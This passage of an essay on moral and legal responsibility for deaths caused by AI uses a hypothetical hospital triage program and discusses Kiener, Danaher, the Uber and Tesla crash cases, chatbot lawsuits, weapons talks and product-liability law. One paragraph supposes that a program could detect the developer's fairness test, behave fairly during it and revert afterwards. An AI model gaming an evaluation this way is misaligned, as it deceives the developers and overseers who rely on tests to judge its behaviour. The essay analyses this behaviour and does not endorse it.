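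Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent and prefer to talk about control gaps. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing it with two narrower concepts, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. It does help to separate questions about control from questions about who knows what. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, several people were at fault, and it was hard to work out how much responsibility each bore. A hospital can reduce that sort of difficulty by keeping good records, but records won't help if the doctors have no time to question a ranking.

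### Too many people to ask

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that the trouble with AI is too much responsibility, not too little. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to shrug and call it bad luck. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, even if he can truthfully say only that he did his best and it wasn't enough.

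Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, even if she wasn't at fault. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan owns the car and has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Both Carol and Dan have to answer for the crash. Adding more responsible people doesn't make any of them less responsible.

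By this standard the daughter could demand an answer from the developer, the hospital, the doctor, whoever approved the program and perhaps a dozen others. Kiener sees a practical dilemma, since the daughter can't question all of them and it would be arbitrary to pick one.

One proposed solution is for someone to volunteer to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for a robot's actions in advance. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, an earlier paper by Kiener, asks whether a declaration can make someone responsible. An obvious objection is that nobody becomes responsible for something just by announcing it. Kiener's newer and better reply is that the volunteer was already one of the people who had to answer, and her declaration only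 makes it fair to single her out.

If Kiener is right, someone can nearly always answer for a death that a machine causes. But a person can answer for a death without being to blame for it, like Kiener's lorry driver, whom the parents would be wrong to blame. Kiener suspects that a good enough practice of answering would leave little need for blame unless it uncovered a fault. This might satisfy a daughter who wants to know why the hospital trusted the program, but perhaps not one who wants somebody punished.

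### Wanting someone to punish

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher argued that robots could create what he called a retribution gap. When something causes a terrible harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. As robots take over more work, they will cause more of these harms. If neither the robots nor the people behind them deserve punishment, people will want retribution but have no proper target for it.

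His argument is partly a prediction about psychology, so it could be right even if wanting retribution is a mistake. The danger is that people will punish whoever is nearest. Kiener's reply doesn't remove this danger, because a person who comes forward to explain is also easy to punish.

Others, such as Peter Königs, accept that there may be responsibility gaps but don't mind them much. Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* lists this group separately from those who deny the gaps. The handbook chapter makes a similar case, arguing that the purposes responsibility might serve can be met in other ways. An engineer can fix the program to prevent the next death even if nobody is to blame, and a funeral can affirm the worth of the person who died.

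Neither point seems to answer the daughter's complaint. Engineers fix a program when someone has a reason to pay them, and a hospital that is never held responsible for bad rankings may never look for them. A funeral honours the dead woman, which may be enough if nobody treated her unfairly, but it doesn't acknowledge unfair treatment if there was any.

Danaher has also argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he notes that people cope with tragic choices by pretending they aren't tragic, by handing them to someone else, or by choosing and living with the decision. A person who is handed the choice takes on its burden, but a machine might not.

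In triage, even a perfect ranking leaves one of the two patients to die, and the Pittsburgh policy already tries to spare treating doctors the distress of choosing. If the program ranks correctly, perhaps it is good that no one feels that distress. But the woman in this version died because of her address, so her death did not result from a tragic choice. Her death would look the same to staff on the ward as one that followed a correct ranking, and only someone who felt obliged to examine the rankings would discover the difference.

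### The triage case with and without understanding

Suppose first that the program understands nothing. Then it isn't responsible for the death. The developer is to blame for not running the address test, which was easy and obvious. The hospital is to blame if it never asked for such a test or never checked the rankings against what happened to patients. The doctor had two records and a few minutes, so she probably isn't to blame unless something should have made her suspicious. She still has to answer to the daughter in Kiener's sense.

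Suppose the machine had all the understanding one could ask for. It has the concept of death, grasps why the woman's death would matter, and could have noticed how the address was affecting its ranking. The developer would still have trained it on the same records and skipped the same test. Hospitals are supposed to check the work of human doctors too, even though doctors understand death.

| | The program understands nothing | The program understands fully |
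|---|---|---|
| Developer | To blame for an obvious test it didn't run | The same |
| Hospital | To blame if it didn't check the rankings | The same, as with human staff |
| Doctor | Must answer, but probably not to blame | Perhaps a better excuse, if she had evidence that the program understood |
| Program | A cause of the death and nothing more | Can be asked to justify the ranking; blame may also require feeling |

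The doctor's position changes because it is more reasonable to rely on a competent colleague than on a gadget. But she would need more evidence of that competence than well-written letters.

A program's understanding could excuse its developer in one way. A program that understood enough might recognise the address test, rank fairly during the test, and go back to using addresses afterwards. The developer would then be like an employer fooled by a clever liar. This excuse gets weaker once developers know that programs can recognise tests, because they then have to plan for it.

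So if a program understands life and death, the main change is that it may have to answer for a death along with everyone who already might. The others could also do wrong in a new way, by letting the program take the blame for what they did.

### Deaths that have reached the courts

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the employee at the wheel, had been looking at her phone. The board listed her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

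A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of probation. She was at fault, but she was the only person convicted and had the least say over how the car worked. It was also foreseeable that a pedestrian would cross a road. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

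Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using its Autopilot system killed Naibel Benavides Leon while the driver was reaching for his phone. The jury found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla said it would appeal. Kiener may be right that blame isn't a fixed amount to be shared out, but a jury still has to decide how much of the compensation each party owes.

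Relatives have also sued the companies behind chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. In January 2026 the parties, including Google, told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at sixteen, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that he had misused it.

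Neither family sued the chatbot, and whether it had any concept of death did not affect whom they could sue, although a system that understood what a boy was telling it might have been a safer product. These cases depend on design, warnings and causation. Causation is especially hard to establish after a suicide, which rarely has a single cause.

### The weapons talks

More than a decade after Heyns told the UN that machines lack morality and mortality, governments still haven't agreed on a treaty about autonomous weapons. Their latest attempt was at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should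 be binding, but gave nobody a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Ziegler's view is clear from his title, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible.

Most governments want more than this. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, citing Reuters) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

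Existing law applies to these weapons in the meantime. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), anyone who uses one must still distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. This can be difficult because the person who switches the weapon on may not know what it will strike, when, or where. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. Both proposals concern what humans can predict and control, regardless of whether a weapon understands anything.

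A machine's lack of a mind matters in one part of the law of war. A commander can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but a war crime normally requires intent. If a weapon can't intend anything, it can't commit a crime, so there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses a survey by the legal scholar Neha Jain of doctrines that might close this gap in liability. A commander who knowingly sends out a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians may himself be guilty of a crime, but a commander who had good reason to trust the weapon may not be.

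### Liability without understanding

Matthias treated moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the responsibility gap he described look wider than it is. The law often requires people to pay for harms they neither foresaw nor controlled. It can do this because compensation doesn't have to express blame.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software such as AI systems. If the hospital were in Europe and had bought the triage program after that date, the daughter would have to prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused her mother's death, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider its ability to keep learning after release. If the program's complexity makes proof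 excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link, as long as the daughter shows that it is likely.

The developer could still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. The defence is a legal version of Matthias's point about foresight, and it would fail here because of the address test. If the program was sound but the hospital misused it, the directive wouldn't cover the daughter's complaint, and she would have to rely on national negligence law.

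Three American states, Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, passed laws saying that an AI system can't be a legal person. The laws also exclude such things as animals or bodies of water. Companies are legal persons in all three states without having feelings, so these laws don't settle whether an AI system could have a mind. They do mean that a program can't own money or be a defendant, so an injured person has to sue somebody else.

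California dealt with the gap more directly. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. That is close to the excuse Matthias thought such defendants were entitled to. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability.

### Answerable machines and evasive companies

Véliz worries that the people who design and sell programs will escape blame, and a 2017 proposal could have made that easier. The European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed this. Under such a law, a company could make a risky system a separate legal entity, insure it for very little and keep the profits elsewhere, as people already do with subsidiaries. Victims might then go uncompensated,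 because a program with no money can't pay them.

Besides the legal risk, people may well feel that adding another responsible party makes the others less responsible, though it doesn't. A hospital could have the program write to the daughter, admit the mistake and promise to do better, and she might then stop asking who had bought it.

There is still a case for treating very capable systems as answerable. If a program ranks patients in ways that no doctor can follow, it may be the best source of an explanation, and a hospital could reasonably require it to give its actual reasons, consider objections and change its later decisions. This would be useful even if the program understood nothing, although it would then be answerable only in a loose sense. If a later program did understand, and could see that using the address had been unfair, refusing to let anyone question it would leave out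 the party that made the decision.

Véliz's worry seems to deserve more weight at present, because companies have an obvious interest in shifting blame and there is little evidence yet that any program could bear a share of it. But her objection is mainly to having a program answer for a death instead of anyone else. A law could require the program to explain itself and also keep a rule like California's. The daughter could then question the program about the ranking and still sue the hospital and the developer.
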